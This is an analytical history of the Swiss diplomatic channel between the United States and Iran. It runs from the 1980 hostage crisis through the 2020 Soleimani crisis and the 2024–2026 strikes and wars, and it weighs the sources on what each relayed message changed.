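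The channel's main weakness in 1980 was that messages went to the wrong people. In late March the White House sent two messages through the Swiss embassy demanding that the Iranian government take charge of the hostages by the end of the month. They reached Bani-Sadr's government, which wanted to comply but could not. Khasanov reports that the United States never got a clear answer and broke off relations a week after the deadline.

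A message can also arrive after the news. The White House announced the failure of the rescue mission at 1 a.m. Washington time, and according to the *Iran Hostage Crisis Chronology of Daily Events*, the Iranian government seems to have learned of the raid from that announcement. The private message could still have been useful, because it said the Americans had left. Even so, Iranian officials spent the day talking about hundreds of marines left behind in the desert, and militia in eastern Iran went out to hunt for them.

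Translation can also change a message's meaning, though this is harder to document. The American texts of 1980 are in English. Bani-Sadr had studied in Paris, and according to Widmer's account of the summons, it mattered that he spoke French. If Lang ever explained an American message to him in French, he used words that nobody in Washington had approved.

The reply takes the same route in reverse. The Iranian foreign minister calls in the Swiss ambassador and gives him a message, which goes to Washington over the Swiss network. Judging by the crisis of January 2020, the reply takes longer than the original message. The first American message arrived within hours, and Zarif sent for Leitner with a message for Washington two days later. The delay probably comes from the time governments need to agree on an answer, rather than from transmission. In October 1962 the Swiss ambassador in Havana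 received an American message for Fidel Castro by telephone, passed it on and reported back to Washington within an hour, according to Brunner, then a junior diplomat at the Swiss embassy there.

Iran also uses the channel to complain. On the Sunday after the strike, it summoned the Swiss envoy to protest threats President Trump had made on Twitter. The Swiss ministry confirmed a meeting and told Swissinfo that its contents were "confidential".

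Iranian officials have had the chance to bypass the Swiss. After Trump reimposed sanctions, he gave the Swiss a telephone number to pass on to Tehran and said he would like the Iranians to call him. In January 2020 they were still writing through the Swiss. Former Swiss ambassadors told Hinshaw and colleagues that the channel works because both governments trust a message to stay confidential, arrive quickly and reach only the people it is meant for. The ambassadors are describing their own service, but Tehran's continued use of it supports their account.

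### What the Swiss add

Switzerland may do more than deliver the text. Mavris writes that it passes on American messages "occasionally with contextual explanation", and adds that it is unclear what this means. It could be as little as telling a minister which American office a text came from. An ambassador might also tell him which sentences Washington means seriously and which are there for show, which comes close to interpreting the message. The former ambassadors say that texts on the channel are always precisely phrased and free of emotion, which should leave little to explain.

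The 1980 record shows more clearly what the Swiss added for the Americans. On 7 April, hours before Carter announced the break in relations, Lang had lunch with Ghotbzadeh, the two lawyers and Archbishop Capucci. In a cable to Washington, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Lang called it "a sad and frustrating luncheon". The guests' last idea was for Capucci to visit Khomeini, and they had little hope of it. Lang's account was his own impression, not a message from the Iranian government. It was probably more useful to the State Department than another formal note, since it meant that the foreign minister himself had run out of options.

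The practice has continued in some form. An American official briefed on the delivery in January 2020 could quote Zarif's angry first reaction, so somebody had reported it along with the formal answer. The Swiss ambassador in Tehran also travels regularly to Washington for closed meetings with officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, who want to hear about Iran's internal politics.

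Switzerland's briefings to the United States on Iran fit poorly with the role of a messenger. They are defensible, because Switzerland represents the United States in Iran and a representative is supposed to inform the government it acts for. But Iran must assume that anything an official lets slip in front of the Swiss ambassador could reach American intelligence. There is no public sign that Switzerland offers Tehran similar briefings on Washington. Iran could also use the arrangement by letting the ambassador see what it wants the Americans to know.

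### Prisoner exchanges

The Swiss role expands most visibly when the two governments exchange prisoners, which builds on Switzerland's consular duties. In Persian Heritage's *US Calls on Iran to Discuss Any Prisoner Swap Via Official Channels*, Brian Hook, then the American special envoy for Iran, argues that Iran should send any messages about detained Americans through the Swiss because the Swiss have consular access to the detainees.

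In December 2019 the two countries released prisoners at the same moment in a special hangar at Zurich airport. Hook and Zarif sat in separate rooms while Swiss officials directed the exchange, which Hinshaw and colleagues call carefully choreographed. It had to be, because each government needed to know that the other would not take back its own prisoner and keep the one it held. Switzerland could provide a place that neither side controlled and officials who could tell each side that the other had done its part. Lang had done something similar when he collected the 52 signatures, but that was on an Iranian runway in 1981, where he had much less control over what happened next.

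How much the Swiss helped shape the terms of the 2019 exchange is not public. Bill Richardson, a former governor of New Mexico who worked with them on it, called the channel the only viable one at the time. Laurent Goetschel, the director of the research institute Swisspeace, told Mavris that Switzerland is "essentially a postman". Mavris adds that Switzerland has acted as a mediator only occasionally, on narrow matters such as prisoner exchanges. There have been repeated indications that money connected with these deals moved through Swiss banks. If so, Switzerland's role in them was closer to holding money than to carrying messages.

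## The exchange of January 2020

The prisoner exchange at Zurich airport in December 2019 did not calm the conflict between the United States and Iran in Iraq. On 27 December rockets killed an American contractor at a base near Kirkuk, and the United States blamed a militia that Iran supports. Two days later it bombed the militia, killing at least 25 of its members. On 31 December pro-Iranian protesters, backed by many of the militia's members, broke into the American embassy compound in Baghdad. At 12:47 a.m. on Friday 3 January, American drones killed Qassem Soleimani, who ran the foreign operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as he left Baghdad airport. *How Trump Pushed U.S. and Iran to the Brink of War* (Baker, Bergman and colleagues, 2020), a New York Times reconstruction, gives the fullest account of the following week. It draws on dozens of interviews, many with unnamed officials.

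### Friday 3 January: the first note

The Trump administration sent its first message through the Swiss as soon as it had confirmed Soleimani's death. Hinshaw and colleagues, relying on American officials, summarize it as "Don't escalate". Neither government has published the text.

Even the messenger's identity is uncertain. Both newspaper reconstructions name the ambassador, Markus Leitner. But in a statement that day, carried in Swissinfo's *Swiss diplomat to Tehran summoned after Iranian general killed*, the Swiss foreign ministry named the chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy when the ambassador is away. The ministry was describing its own employee at the time, so its version is probably right for the morning visit. The ministry also made clear that Iran had called the meeting to protest. The Swiss diplomat heard Iran's position and "in turn delivered the message of the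 United States", according to the ministry's statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Swiss deliver US message to Iran over Soleimani killing*.

Zarif, the foreign minister, responded to the note by calling Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, a bully and blaming the United States for "all the problems", according to an American official whom Hinshaw and colleagues quote. On television that night Zarif spoke of a "foolish message" and said the Swiss diplomat had returned in the evening to collect a "decisive response in writing". Iran therefore answered within a day, and the better-known message of 5 January was at least its second.

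Iranian and American officials disagree about what the note asked for. Rear Admiral Ali Fadavi, deputy commander of the Guards, told state television on the Friday night that the Americans had said any revenge should be "in proportion to what we did", according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says US has asked for ‘proportionate response’ to Soleimani’s killing* (2020). Israel National News reported a different claim by Mohsen Baharvand, a deputy foreign minister, that Washington had demanded that Iran not respond at all and Iran had immediately refused. American officials disputed Fadavi's account, and analysts told Baker and colleagues they doubted that the note was so explicit.

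Fadavi's version and the American one are closer than they look. Baker and colleagues describe the note as a warning against any retaliation that would provoke Trump into further military action. This implies a smaller retaliation might not provoke him, so an Iranian officer could fairly summarise the note as a request for a proportionate response. American officials could hardly admit to having told Iran how hard it might hit American soldiers. Fadavi may have been boasting, since his wording makes the Americans sound anxious. But he spoke four days before Iran fired its missiles, so he did not invent the request afterwards to excuse a strike that killed nobody.

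In public that Friday, Trump said he had acted "to stop a war", and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, promised "severe revenge", according to New Lines Magazine's *Target Trump*.

### The weekend: 52 targets and a protest note

*Iran and U.S. Trade Threats in Fallout From General's Killing* (Jacobs and Wadhams, 2020) reports that by Saturday Iran was promising a protracted response and Washington was warning against reprisals. Trump tweeted that he had picked out 52 targets, one for each hostage Iran released in 1981, and that some were heritage sites. He threatened to hit them "VERY FAST AND VERY HARD" if Iran attacked Americans or American assets. His defense secretary, Mark Esper, publicly disavowed the threat to cultural sites, saying that attacking them would be a war crime. An official later told Baker and colleagues that the real target list contained no cultural sites. On Sunday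 Zarif answered on Twitter that barbarians had burned Iran's libraries for thousands of years, but they were gone and Iran was still there.

That same Sunday, 5 January, Zarif called in the Swiss ambassador and gave him a message for Washington that was "more restrained", according to the American officials who spoke to Hinshaw and colleagues. The Iranian foreign ministry's account of the day, in Iran Watch's *Foreign Ministry Summons Swiss Envoy over Trump's Threats* (2020), is quite different. In it, Zarif's deputy, Abbas Araghchi, receives the ambassador and hands him "a strong note of protest". Araghchi likened Trump's threat to the Mongol invasion and reserved Iran's right to respond at a time and place of its choosing. The ambassador said he would convey this.

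There may have been two meetings. If there was only one, the ministry may have published the protest for its audience at home and left out anything calmer. Or the American officials may have found the note restrained because they were comparing it with Zarif's tweets. The Swiss kept the contents confidential, so nobody outside the three governments can tell which explanation is right.

### The missile strike and the message after it

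On 7 January Zarif told ABC News (2020) that Iran had never put American civilians on its target list, which suggested that Iran would hit a military target. Ali Shamkhani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the same day that the council had discussed 13 scenarios for revenge, and that even the weakest could be "a historic nightmare" for the Americans.

The attack began at about 5:30 that afternoon in Washington, which was 1:30 on Wednesday morning in Iraq. Iran fired 16 ballistic missiles, of which 11 landed at Al Asad, an air base in the western desert. It aimed others at a base in Erbil, in the north. When the missiles stopped, American commanders kept their troops in the shelters in case more were coming.

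Then Iran sent word through the Swiss that its retaliation was over. The Swiss passed the message by encrypted fax to their embassy in Washington and on to Brian Hook, the special representative for Iran, two minutes after the Iranians gave it to them. Trump and Pompeo saw it within five minutes, according to Baker and colleagues. Two minutes seems too short for a diplomat to carry a paper across Tehran from the foreign ministry to a sealed room in the Swiss embassy there. The Iranians may have telephoned the message or brought it to the embassy themselves, or the officials may have counted only from when the Swiss began to transmit.

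Others besides the Swiss also carried messages. According to *Iran sent ‘multiple messages’ to US that its attacks were done*, a CNN report published by KVIA, Iran used at least three back channels, starting late Tuesday, to send the same message. CNN's source, described only as familiar with the matter, said Iran was waiting to see how the United States would respond. The Americans answered that they cared as much about the militias Iran supported as about Iran's own forces.

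Zarif made much the same announcement on Twitter, writing that Iran "took & concluded proportionate measures in self-defense" and did not seek escalation or war. Minutes later Trump tweeted "All is well!", according to a timeline published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2020). On Wednesday morning Trump announced new sanctions and said that Iran "appears to be standing down", but did not mention the Swiss message.

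Iran's public position was less settled than the message suggested. On Thursday its ambassador to the United Nations, Majid Takht Ravanchi, said that Iran had finished retaliating (WBUR's *The View From Iran* (2020)). The same day, a senior Guards commander, Abdollah Araghi, promised "harsher revenge soon" (DW's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards warn of 'harsher revenge'* (2020)). Another Guards officer, Mohammad Reza Naqdi, later called the missile attack "merely a declaration" of Iran's determination to respond (quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Zarif Slams US Strike That Left Only 'One Hand' From Soleimani*). In Baker and colleagues' account, the message ended the reprisal "for now", a qualification that later retellings tend to drop.

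A few hours after the missile attack, Iranian forces mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran with a missile. All 176 people on board died, the worst loss of life that week.

### The casualty record

The Pentagon at first wrongly reported no casualties, and Iranian television wrongly claimed that the missiles had killed 80 Americans. On 16 January the American military said that 11 soldiers had been hurt. It raised the count to 34 on 24 January, to 50 on 28 January and to 109 on 11 February. Nearly all the later additions were traumatic brain injuries from the blasts, which can take days to show. Trump called the injuries "not very serious". Military doctors eventually diagnosed 110 cases of traumatic brain injury, according to Iran Times (2021), and 24 soldiers had received the Purple Heart, the American decoration for combat wounds, by March 2021. One of them, Sergeant Kimo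 Keltz, told CBS News that he might have the symptoms for the rest of his life.

No American died. On the Tuesday night Trump believed that no American had even been injured, and he made his decision on that basis.

### Did the channel prevent a war?

Several people have given the Swiss a lot of credit. Widmer wrote a week later that Switzerland had played a major part in preventing a war. Baker and colleagues write that the last message "persuaded the president to stand down". A senior American official told Hinshaw and colleagues that the Swiss system was "like a light that never turns off". In *Iran*, a Swissinfo interview published that month, the Iranian ambassador in Bern, Mohammad Reza Haji Karim Jabbari, said that things could be worse without Switzerland.

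These witnesses had reasons to praise the channel. The American officials served an administration under attack for recklessness, and careful private messages made it look more prudent. Jabbari praised the Swiss in an interview that also covered their efforts to get medicine into Iran despite American sanctions. The Swiss wanted Washington's permission for their banks to finance that trade. The witnesses may still have been telling the truth, and their praise is more credible because it came from officials on both sides. But hardly any of them made a specific claim, under their own names, about what a message said or changed.

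Philippe Welti, a former Swiss ambassador to Iran, argues in *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran* (Welti, 2026) that channels like the Swiss one have prevented escalation "time and again", and gives January 2020 as his example. Yet he acknowledges that he "can only assume" that encrypted messages reached the Iranian foreign ministry through the embassy, and writes that both governments "must have been" sending calmer messages than their public ones. Welti used to run these communications, so his guess is better than most, but it is an inference from how the channel normally works.

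A simpler explanation for the outcome is that the missiles killed nobody. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said that the United States "had a plan to retaliate if Americans died" (Stars and Stripes' *New footage shows Iran’s missile strike on US compound in Iraq*). Trump had already agreed to possible targets, including an Iranian oil and gas facility and a Guards command ship. The events of December support this explanation. American intelligence had learned from intercepted communications that Iran did not mean to escalate with the rocket attacks in Iraq, and that the contractor near Kirkuk had died by bad luck. The United States still struck back, because an American had died. Trump seems to have responded much more to deaths than to evidence of Iran's intentions.

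Whether Iran tried to avoid killing anyone is disputed. An Iranian diplomat said afterwards that it had, and some American officials believed him. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that Iran had meant to kill. McKenzie agreed, on more detailed grounds. He knew that Iran was buying commercial satellite pictures of Al Asad and waited until it had bought the last one of the day before moving people and aircraft out, according to Army Times' *Iran used commercial satellite images to monitor US forces before attack* (2021). The missiles then hit the places where the aircraft had been parked. He estimated that without the evacuation they would have killed or wounded 100 to 150 Americans. The evacuation was McKenzie's own decision, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance, but the pattern of damage supports him. The Institute for the Study of War likewise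 judged, in *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025), that Iran had risked a forceful American response more in 2020 than with its missile strike of June 2025.

Iran's often-cited warning to Iraq probably did not save the Americans. The Iraqi prime minister, Adil Abdul Mahdi, received a spoken message after midnight that an attack was imminent and that Iran would strike only where American forces were, without naming the places (Al Arabiya's *Iran sent warning to Iraqi PM before attack on military base in Iraq* (2020)). By then it was past four in the afternoon in Washington. American intelligence agencies had alerted the White House shortly after two, according to an early New York Times account reprinted in the NZ Herald, so the Americans knew nearly two hours before the Iraqis, if not more. The warning is better evidence that Iran wanted to avoid killing Iraqis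 and perhaps to let word get around. The historian Klaus Larres suggested in Snopes that Iran might also have given notice through the Swiss, but he called this hard to verify. Baker and colleagues attribute the Americans' advance warning to satellite images and intercepts.

Other governments also tried to calm the situation. President Emmanuel Macron of France spoke to Trump on the Sunday and to Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, on the Tuesday. A senior German diplomat texted his Iranian counterpart to urge calm and got a short, polite answer. The Saudi crown prince sent his brother to the White House. France and Japan offered to mediate, which annoyed Trump, who dislikes middlemen. The Swiss may have avoided annoying him because they were delivering his messages and had no proposals of their own.

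Both leaders may have wanted to stop anyway. Trump had called off a strike on Iran the previous June with ten minutes to go, and on the Tuesday he told advisers that he would rather avoid further fighting. Gina Haspel, the director of the CIA, had predicted before the killing that Iran would most likely respond with an ineffectual missile strike on bases in Iraq. When that happened, Esper told the president there was no rush and suggested they "all sleep on it". Zarif's tweet shows that Iran's government was ready to treat the matter as closed. McKenzie later drew a harsher lesson, that Iran respects strength and exploits weakness (The Jerusalem Post).

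The Swiss channel probably made it easier and quicker for the two governments to stop, but there is little evidence that it was the reason they did. If the Swiss fax machine had broken down that night, Trump would still have had Zarif's tweet and the same message from at least two other channels, and still no soldiers would have died. War seems much more likely in a case where the fax worked but a hundred soldiers had died, since the same message would have reached a president with a plan for retaliation in front of him.

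### What each message could have added

When the first American note reached Tehran, Iran did not know whether more strikes were coming. A Lebanese activist with ties to Iran's allies told Baker and colleagues that they feared the killing was the first stage of a wider plan. The fear was reasonable, because American forces had also tried and failed to kill a Guards commander in Yemen that same night. A promise that the operation was over would have been valuable, but no published account mentions one in the note. The Iranians also did not know which targets Trump had approved. The note seems to have given them a general warning about going too far, and Trump tweeted a cruder version of it the next day.

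Still, the note may have helped Iran interpret the tweet. Micheline Calmy-Rey, a former Swiss foreign minister, argued that the Americans could use the channel to explain that they did not want escalation, which they could not do on Twitter (1815.ch's *Schweiz spielt laut Irans Botschafter eine einflussreiche Rolle*). That is plausible, because an Iranian official who had read only the tweet might have concluded that Trump was looking for an excuse to attack.

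The Americans could have learned from Zarif's message of 5 January that Iran's public fury was partly meant for a domestic audience, but probably not what Iran would do, because Iran's leaders may not yet have known. In CBS News' *Inside the attack that almost sent the U.S. to war with Iran*, McKenzie recalls several days of "very ominous silence" and attributes it to disorganisation, since Soleimani would normally have told the others what to do. Zarif also did not command the missiles, and the Americans learned about the attack by watching Iran move them.

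Zarif also tweeted nearly everything in the last Iranian message. Baker and colleagues do not say when Trump saw the message, so he may have read the tweet first. The message's main advantages were that it was an official communication to the American government and that it arrived while officials were still working out what the missiles had hit and planning a response. Randall Rogan, a professor of communication, argues in VOA's *Did Tweets Help Deescalate Recent US-Iran Tensions?* that the public and private messages worked together, with the tweets letting both leaders save face while diplomats carried the fuller version.

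The American reply about the militias was the most specific message of the week. Iran could declare its own retaliation finished while the militias in Iraq carried on, and the Americans told Iran they would not accept a distinction between the two. On Wednesday evening Vice President Mike Pence said that American intelligence had picked up Iranian messages telling those militias not to attack American targets. Iran may have sent these messages in response to the American demand or before it arrived. CNN does not say whether the American reply went through the Swiss.

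## The Swiss channel in the strikes and wars of 2024 to 2026

The crisis of January 2020 lasted less than a week, and the Swiss embassy in Tehran stayed open throughout. Between 2024 and 2026, the channel had to work during two Iranian attacks on Israel and two wars in which the United States bombed Iran. During each war, the Swiss had to keep it running for weeks without any Swiss diplomats in Tehran.

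### How much warning Iran gave in April 2024

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed the consular section of Iran's embassy in Damascus, killing seven officers of the Revolutionary Guards, including the general responsible for Syria and Lebanon. Iran summoned the Swiss chargé d'affaires in Tehran at midnight. The journalist Saeed Azimi, writing for the Stimson Center, an American research institute, reports from unnamed sources that Iran also had a message for Washington that a response was imminent and that the United States should stay out of it.

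Messages went back and forth until the attack. An American official said on a press call that Washington had sent Iran "a series of direct communications through the Swiss channel" (White House, 2024). Azimi names the Turkish foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, as a second carrier. Fidan spoke to Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, on 11 April and then gave the American message to his Iranian counterpart, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian. Amir-Abdollahian asked Fidan in return not to let the Americans attack Iran from bases in Turkey. Fidan responded positively to the request, which a Swiss diplomat could only have passed on.

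On the night of 13 April Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel, the United States and their partners shot down nearly all of them. Iran then claimed it had given its neighbours and the United States 72 hours' notice, according to Swissinfo's *Iran-Israel tensions*. An American official called this "absolutely not true". John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, called the whole story "ridiculous", according to The Iran Primer's *News Digest*.

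The two accounts are largely compatible. Amir-Abdollahian later said only that Iran had sent "clear messages" that its decision to punish Israel was final. Kirby denied only that anyone had told the United States the specific time, targets or types of weapon (Swissinfo reported both statements). The official on the press call conceded that Iran had been "very clear" that it would respond. The Swiss therefore probably passed on an announcement that an attack was coming, without the details that would have helped to stop it. Both governments also had reasons to exaggerate. Iran had just fired a huge salvo that did almost no damage, and could save face by suggesting that it had held back. The Biden administration had just helped to defend Israel and did not want to look as if it had arranged the attack with Tehran.

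### The message sent during the attack

Iran sent another message through the Swiss during the attack. The American official described it as "basically suggesting that they were finished after this". According to an Associated Press report on the PBS website, Iran told the Americans that they were seeing its entire response.

General Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, told state television that Iran had also used the Swiss embassy to warn Washington that American bases "will not be secure" if the United States helped Israel with its next moves (quoted by The Local). In effect, Iran was offering to stop if the United States stayed out of any Israeli retaliation. American officials said they would not have joined one anyway, so the threat may have been unnecessary.

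Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of who met the Swiss ambassador, Nadine Olivieri Lozano, that night. An adviser to the interior minister claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had summoned her to one of their bases at 3 a.m., bypassing the foreign ministry. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, wrote that the New York Times had confirmed the story, and that the Guards had threatened to "destroy the entire region" if the Americans took the slightest action. The foreign ministry denied the summons, according to Iran International's *Iranian Foreign Ministry Denies Swiss Envoy Summoned By IRGC* (2024). The denial is weak evidence, because the ministry had a reason to deny a story that made it look powerless.

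If the Guards did summon her, the Swiss for once got a message directly from the people firing the missiles. In 1980, by contrast, the ministers who received American messages did not control the hostages. The timing also fits, since 3 a.m. in Tehran in April is 7:30 p.m. in Washington, an hour and a half before President Joe Biden telephoned the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to discuss what to do next.

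There is no sign that the Iranian message changed that conversation. The American official said that Biden wanted to slow things down and that Israel had come out far ahead because the defences had worked. As in January 2020, the attack did little harm, which made it easier to stop the escalation. Israel still struck back the following Friday, hitting an air-defence system at an air base in Isfahan.

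### October 2024: silence before, a message after

Iran attacked Israel again on 1 October 2024, this time with missiles alone, after Israel had killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah and a Guards commander in Beirut. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran and the United States had exchanged no messages beforehand, according to The New Arab's *Iran says 'no exchange' of messages with US before attack on Israel*. Reuters had reported otherwise, but the State Department also denied receiving a warning (Iran International's *Iran's FM denies notifying US before missile strike on Israel*). The two governments had contradicted each other on this point in April, so their agreement in October is some evidence that Iran sent no warning.

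Iran had a good military reason not to announce its October attack. The Americans had used the ten days before the April attack to move ships and aircraft into place and organise their partners. The Guards claimed that 90 percent of their missiles hit their targets in October. That may be a boast, but a warning would hardly have improved Iran's chances.

Afterwards Iran used the Swiss embassy again. Araghchi said Iran had told the Americans that it was acting in self-defence under the United Nations Charter, that the operation was over, and that American forces would face a "harsh response" if they intervened. The message was essentially the same as in January 2020 and April 2024. Iran was probably willing to send it each time because being told that an attack is over does not help the defenders shoot down the missiles.

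### June 2025: the first closure

Between crises, Iran used the Swiss channel mainly to protest. On 31 March 2025, a senior Iranian foreign ministry official summoned the Swiss chargé d'affaires and issued "an official warning" about President Trump's threats, according to Rudaw's *Iran summons Swiss envoy to protest US ‘threats,’ potential Israeli ‘mischief’* (2025).

On 13 June Israel began bombing nuclear and military sites in Iran. Iran summoned the Swiss ambassador at the start of the war (Swissinfo's *Israel attacks*) and repeatedly over the following week. It complained about Israel's attacks as well as Trump's threats, according to The New Region's *Switzerland, Australia temporarily close Tehran embassies* (2025). Switzerland represents American but not Israeli interests in Iran, so Iran was evidently holding the United States responsible for what Israel did.

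The FDFA's *Switzerland reopens its embassy in Iran* (2025), a running log of official statements, records that five of the Swiss staff left for Turkmenistan on 17 June. The other seven, including Ambassador Olivieri Lozano, left overland for Azerbaijan on 20 June, and the embassy closed. The local employees could no longer reach the building safely.

Two days later the United States bombed Iran. No Swiss diplomat was in Tehran to carry a message to the foreign ministry. The FDFA said on 23 June that it was keeping the channel open, but gave no example of its use. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. The ambassador and a small team returned through Azerbaijan on 5 July, and the embassy reopened the next day without consular services.

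### The war of 2026 and the second closure

On 26 February 2026, American and Iranian officials met in Geneva to discuss Iran's nuclear programme. Oman mediated and Switzerland hosted. Geneva Solutions (2026), a Swiss news service, writes that the talks ended with some claims of progress, including by Swiss officials. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

According to Mavris's *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?*, Swiss consular officials said they had no warning. That was embarrassing for Switzerland, which had just hosted the talks, but receiving one would have been worse, because Iran could have concluded that Swiss officials had talked of progress to deceive it.

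On 2 March the Swiss foreign ministry told Reuters that the channel had stayed active since the attack. *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says* (Farge, 2026) quotes a ministry email saying that the channel was "available to both parties and operates in both directions". The ministry gave no details. "Available" is a cautious word, because a channel can be available for weeks without anyone using it.

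At that point the embassy was still working. Four Swiss employees left Iran the next day. The ambassador, Olivier Bangerter, stayed with five others through another week of bombing before they too left by land on 11 March. The ministry informed both governments and closed the embassy.

### A mandate without a person in Tehran

The FDFA (2026) wrote in its announcement of the closure that the protecting power mandate "can be exercised independently of geographical location". It had said this in nearly the same words in June 2025.

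The claim is legally sound. Article 45 of the Vienna Convention lets the sending state choose any protecting power acceptable to the host state, and it does not require that power to keep staff in the host's capital. Sweden kept its mandate to represent the United States in North Korea during its diplomats' long absence from Pyongyang.

The Swiss could still pass messages. Switzerland and Iran have normal diplomatic relations, and Iran has an embassy in Bern. Washington could give a text to the Swiss as usual, and the Swiss could hand it to the Iranians in Bern or telephone someone in Tehran. The ministry has not explained which method it used. Either would bypass the encrypted fax in Tehran, which probably had nobody to operate it. Final delivery would then depend on Iran's own communications, during an air war against an enemy very good at intercepting them.

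Warning citizens of danger is one consular task that also works well at a distance. On the first day of the 2025 war, the Foreign Interests Section published an alert telling Americans to leave Iran at once, or to shelter in place if they could not (Swiss Embassy in Tehran's *Iran Security Alert* (2025)). The Swiss can post such warnings from Bern, as the ministry said it was doing on its website during both closures, but they cannot visit prisoners or hand over passports from there.

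Working from Bern, the Swiss also lose much of what they used to add to a message. A diplomat there cannot answer a midnight summons in Tehran, as the Swiss chargé did in April 2024. He also cannot see who else is in the room or notice over lunch that a foreign minister has run out of ideas. The Americans valued Lang's reports of such details. With the ambassador gone, they would have had to do without them while they were bombing Iran, when they most needed to know how its government was coping.

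The ministry's own statements show that presence in Tehran matters. When the embassy reopened in July 2025, the ministry announced that Switzerland was "once again in a position to fulfil its role as a protecting power". This is hard to reconcile with its claim two weeks earlier that the mandate did not depend on location. Its wording was more careful the following year. FDFA's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026), published on 24 April, says that Switzerland could again act "directly from Iran" and that the channel had stayed open in the meantime.

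Four Swiss employees had returned that week under a chargé d'affaires, after Switzerland consulted Iran and the United States. The team was there to assess whether the rest of the staff could follow. It could not yet offer consular services.

### Pakistan takes the lead

The United States and Iran had already agreed a ceasefire in early April, while the Swiss embassy was shut, and prepared to send delegations to Islamabad. Geneva Solutions wrote that Pakistan had taken the lead as mediator and that Switzerland had been "somewhat sidelined". According to the article, Bern was still in contact with everyone, but "the decisions are being made elsewhere".

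The closure can explain only part of this. Oman had mediated the February talks in Geneva while the Swiss embassy in Tehran was still open. It had also carried messages between American and Iranian officials at secret talks in January 2024. Cyrus Schayegh, a historian at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, told Swissinfo that spring that Gulf states had contacts in Iran that the Swiss might lack, and that they would be caught in the crossfire of a breakdown between Washington and Tehran. He expected the Swiss to go on handling everyday business.

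Pakistan was also Iran's protecting power in Washington. In 2026 it was mediating between Iran and the United States, while Switzerland, the American protecting power in Tehran, mostly waited for requests. Iran had turned to the state that represented it, as it did with Algeria in 1980. The Swiss now argue about whether a mediator needs neutrality or influence more.

Gulf governments could also make requests of their own. In May Trump said he had postponed a "very major attack" on Iran after the leaders of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar asked him to, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He may have had other reasons to wait. A state that speaks only for another government cannot make such a request without stepping outside its role.

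### The private warning about the Strait of Hormuz

Earlier in May the United States had prepared an operation called Project Freedom to "guide" merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. On the Sunday before it began, a senior American official privately told Iran about the operation and warned it not to interfere, according to Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation*. Axios does not say how the message was sent. It may have gone through the Swiss, who had a small team in Tehran again, through Pakistan, or directly to Iran.

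Iran attacked anyway on the Monday, striking at American warships and commercial vessels, and at targets in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates reported another missile and drone attack on the Tuesday.

The warning may have stopped Iranian commanders from mistaking a convoy operation for a new offensive. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Iranian attacks were "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations", and the American side treated the ceasefire as still in force. But Caine had reason to play the attacks down, and Iran may have limited them for reasons unrelated to the warning.

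The message also failed to persuade Iran to let the ships through. Iran understood the operation and objected to it, so a clearer or faster message would not have removed the objection. Advance notice may even have given the Guards time to prepare. The speaker of the Iranian parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, boasted afterwards that Iran had created a "new equation".

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave another explanation, saying that the Guards sometimes act "outside the bounds" of what Iranian negotiators would like. If he was right, the Americans had warned people who could not order the Guards to hold fire. The same difficulty arose in 1980, and using a different intermediary would not solve it. But this explanation also suited Hegseth, since it let Washington keep talking to Iran's negotiators after Iran had attacked American ships.

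The private message added little to what Trump said in public when he announced the operation on social media the same evening. Shipping companies seem to have trusted neither Iran to hold back nor the United States to protect them. Two American-flagged ships went through the strait on the Monday and none on the Tuesday.

### Bürgenstock: the Swiss as hosts

On 18 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding giving them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Iranian state media credited Pakistan with the mediation and named the document after Islamabad, as in Press TV's *Iranian delegation arrives in Switzerland to follow up on Islamabad memorandum* (2026). The talks on carrying it out took place at Bürgenstock, the resort above Lake Lucerne where Mexico had signed its mandate two years earlier.

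The U.S.-Iran talks were due to begin on Friday 19 June, but the parties postponed them. The next day the Swiss foreign ministry said it was providing a "discreet and reliable setting", but would not say who was there or what they were discussing (Xinhua's *Switzerland says continues to provide discreet, reliable setting for U.S.-Iran talks* (2026)). American media had already reported that Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, was in Switzerland and that Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, was on the way.

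Delegations from the United States, Iran, Pakistan and Qatar held the main meeting on Sunday 21 June. Vice President JD Vance and Kushner attended for the Americans, according to The National's *US-Iran talks get off to a shaky start* (2026). The Pakistani prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, came in person (RFE/RL's *Delegations Gather For US-Iran Summit Amid Fragile Regional Truce*). Switzerland was not among the delegations, but its foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, met Araghchi separately before the talks (Swissinfo's *Swiss foreign minister meets Iranian counterpart*, 2026).

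By the Swiss ministry's definitions, this was facilitation rather than mediation, much like the meetings at the Hotel Bellevue in 1980. Unlike in 1980, nobody used a false name, and photographers took pictures of the American vice president at the meeting.

When Trump threatened new attacks on the day of the direct meeting, the Iranian delegation protested to the American side on the spot. A year earlier, Iran would have summoned the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, who usually relays such protests, and waited for her to pass the message to Washington.

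Qatar and Pakistan, not Switzerland, announced that the first round was over and that lower-ranking officials would hold technical talks that week (Swissinfo's *Iran, US to pursue technical talks in Switzerland* (2026)). By 25 June the Americans were saying that the talks would continue in Switzerland, while Tehran was already playing down its nuclear commitments (Swissinfo's *US says technical talks with Iran to take place in Switzerland* (2026)).

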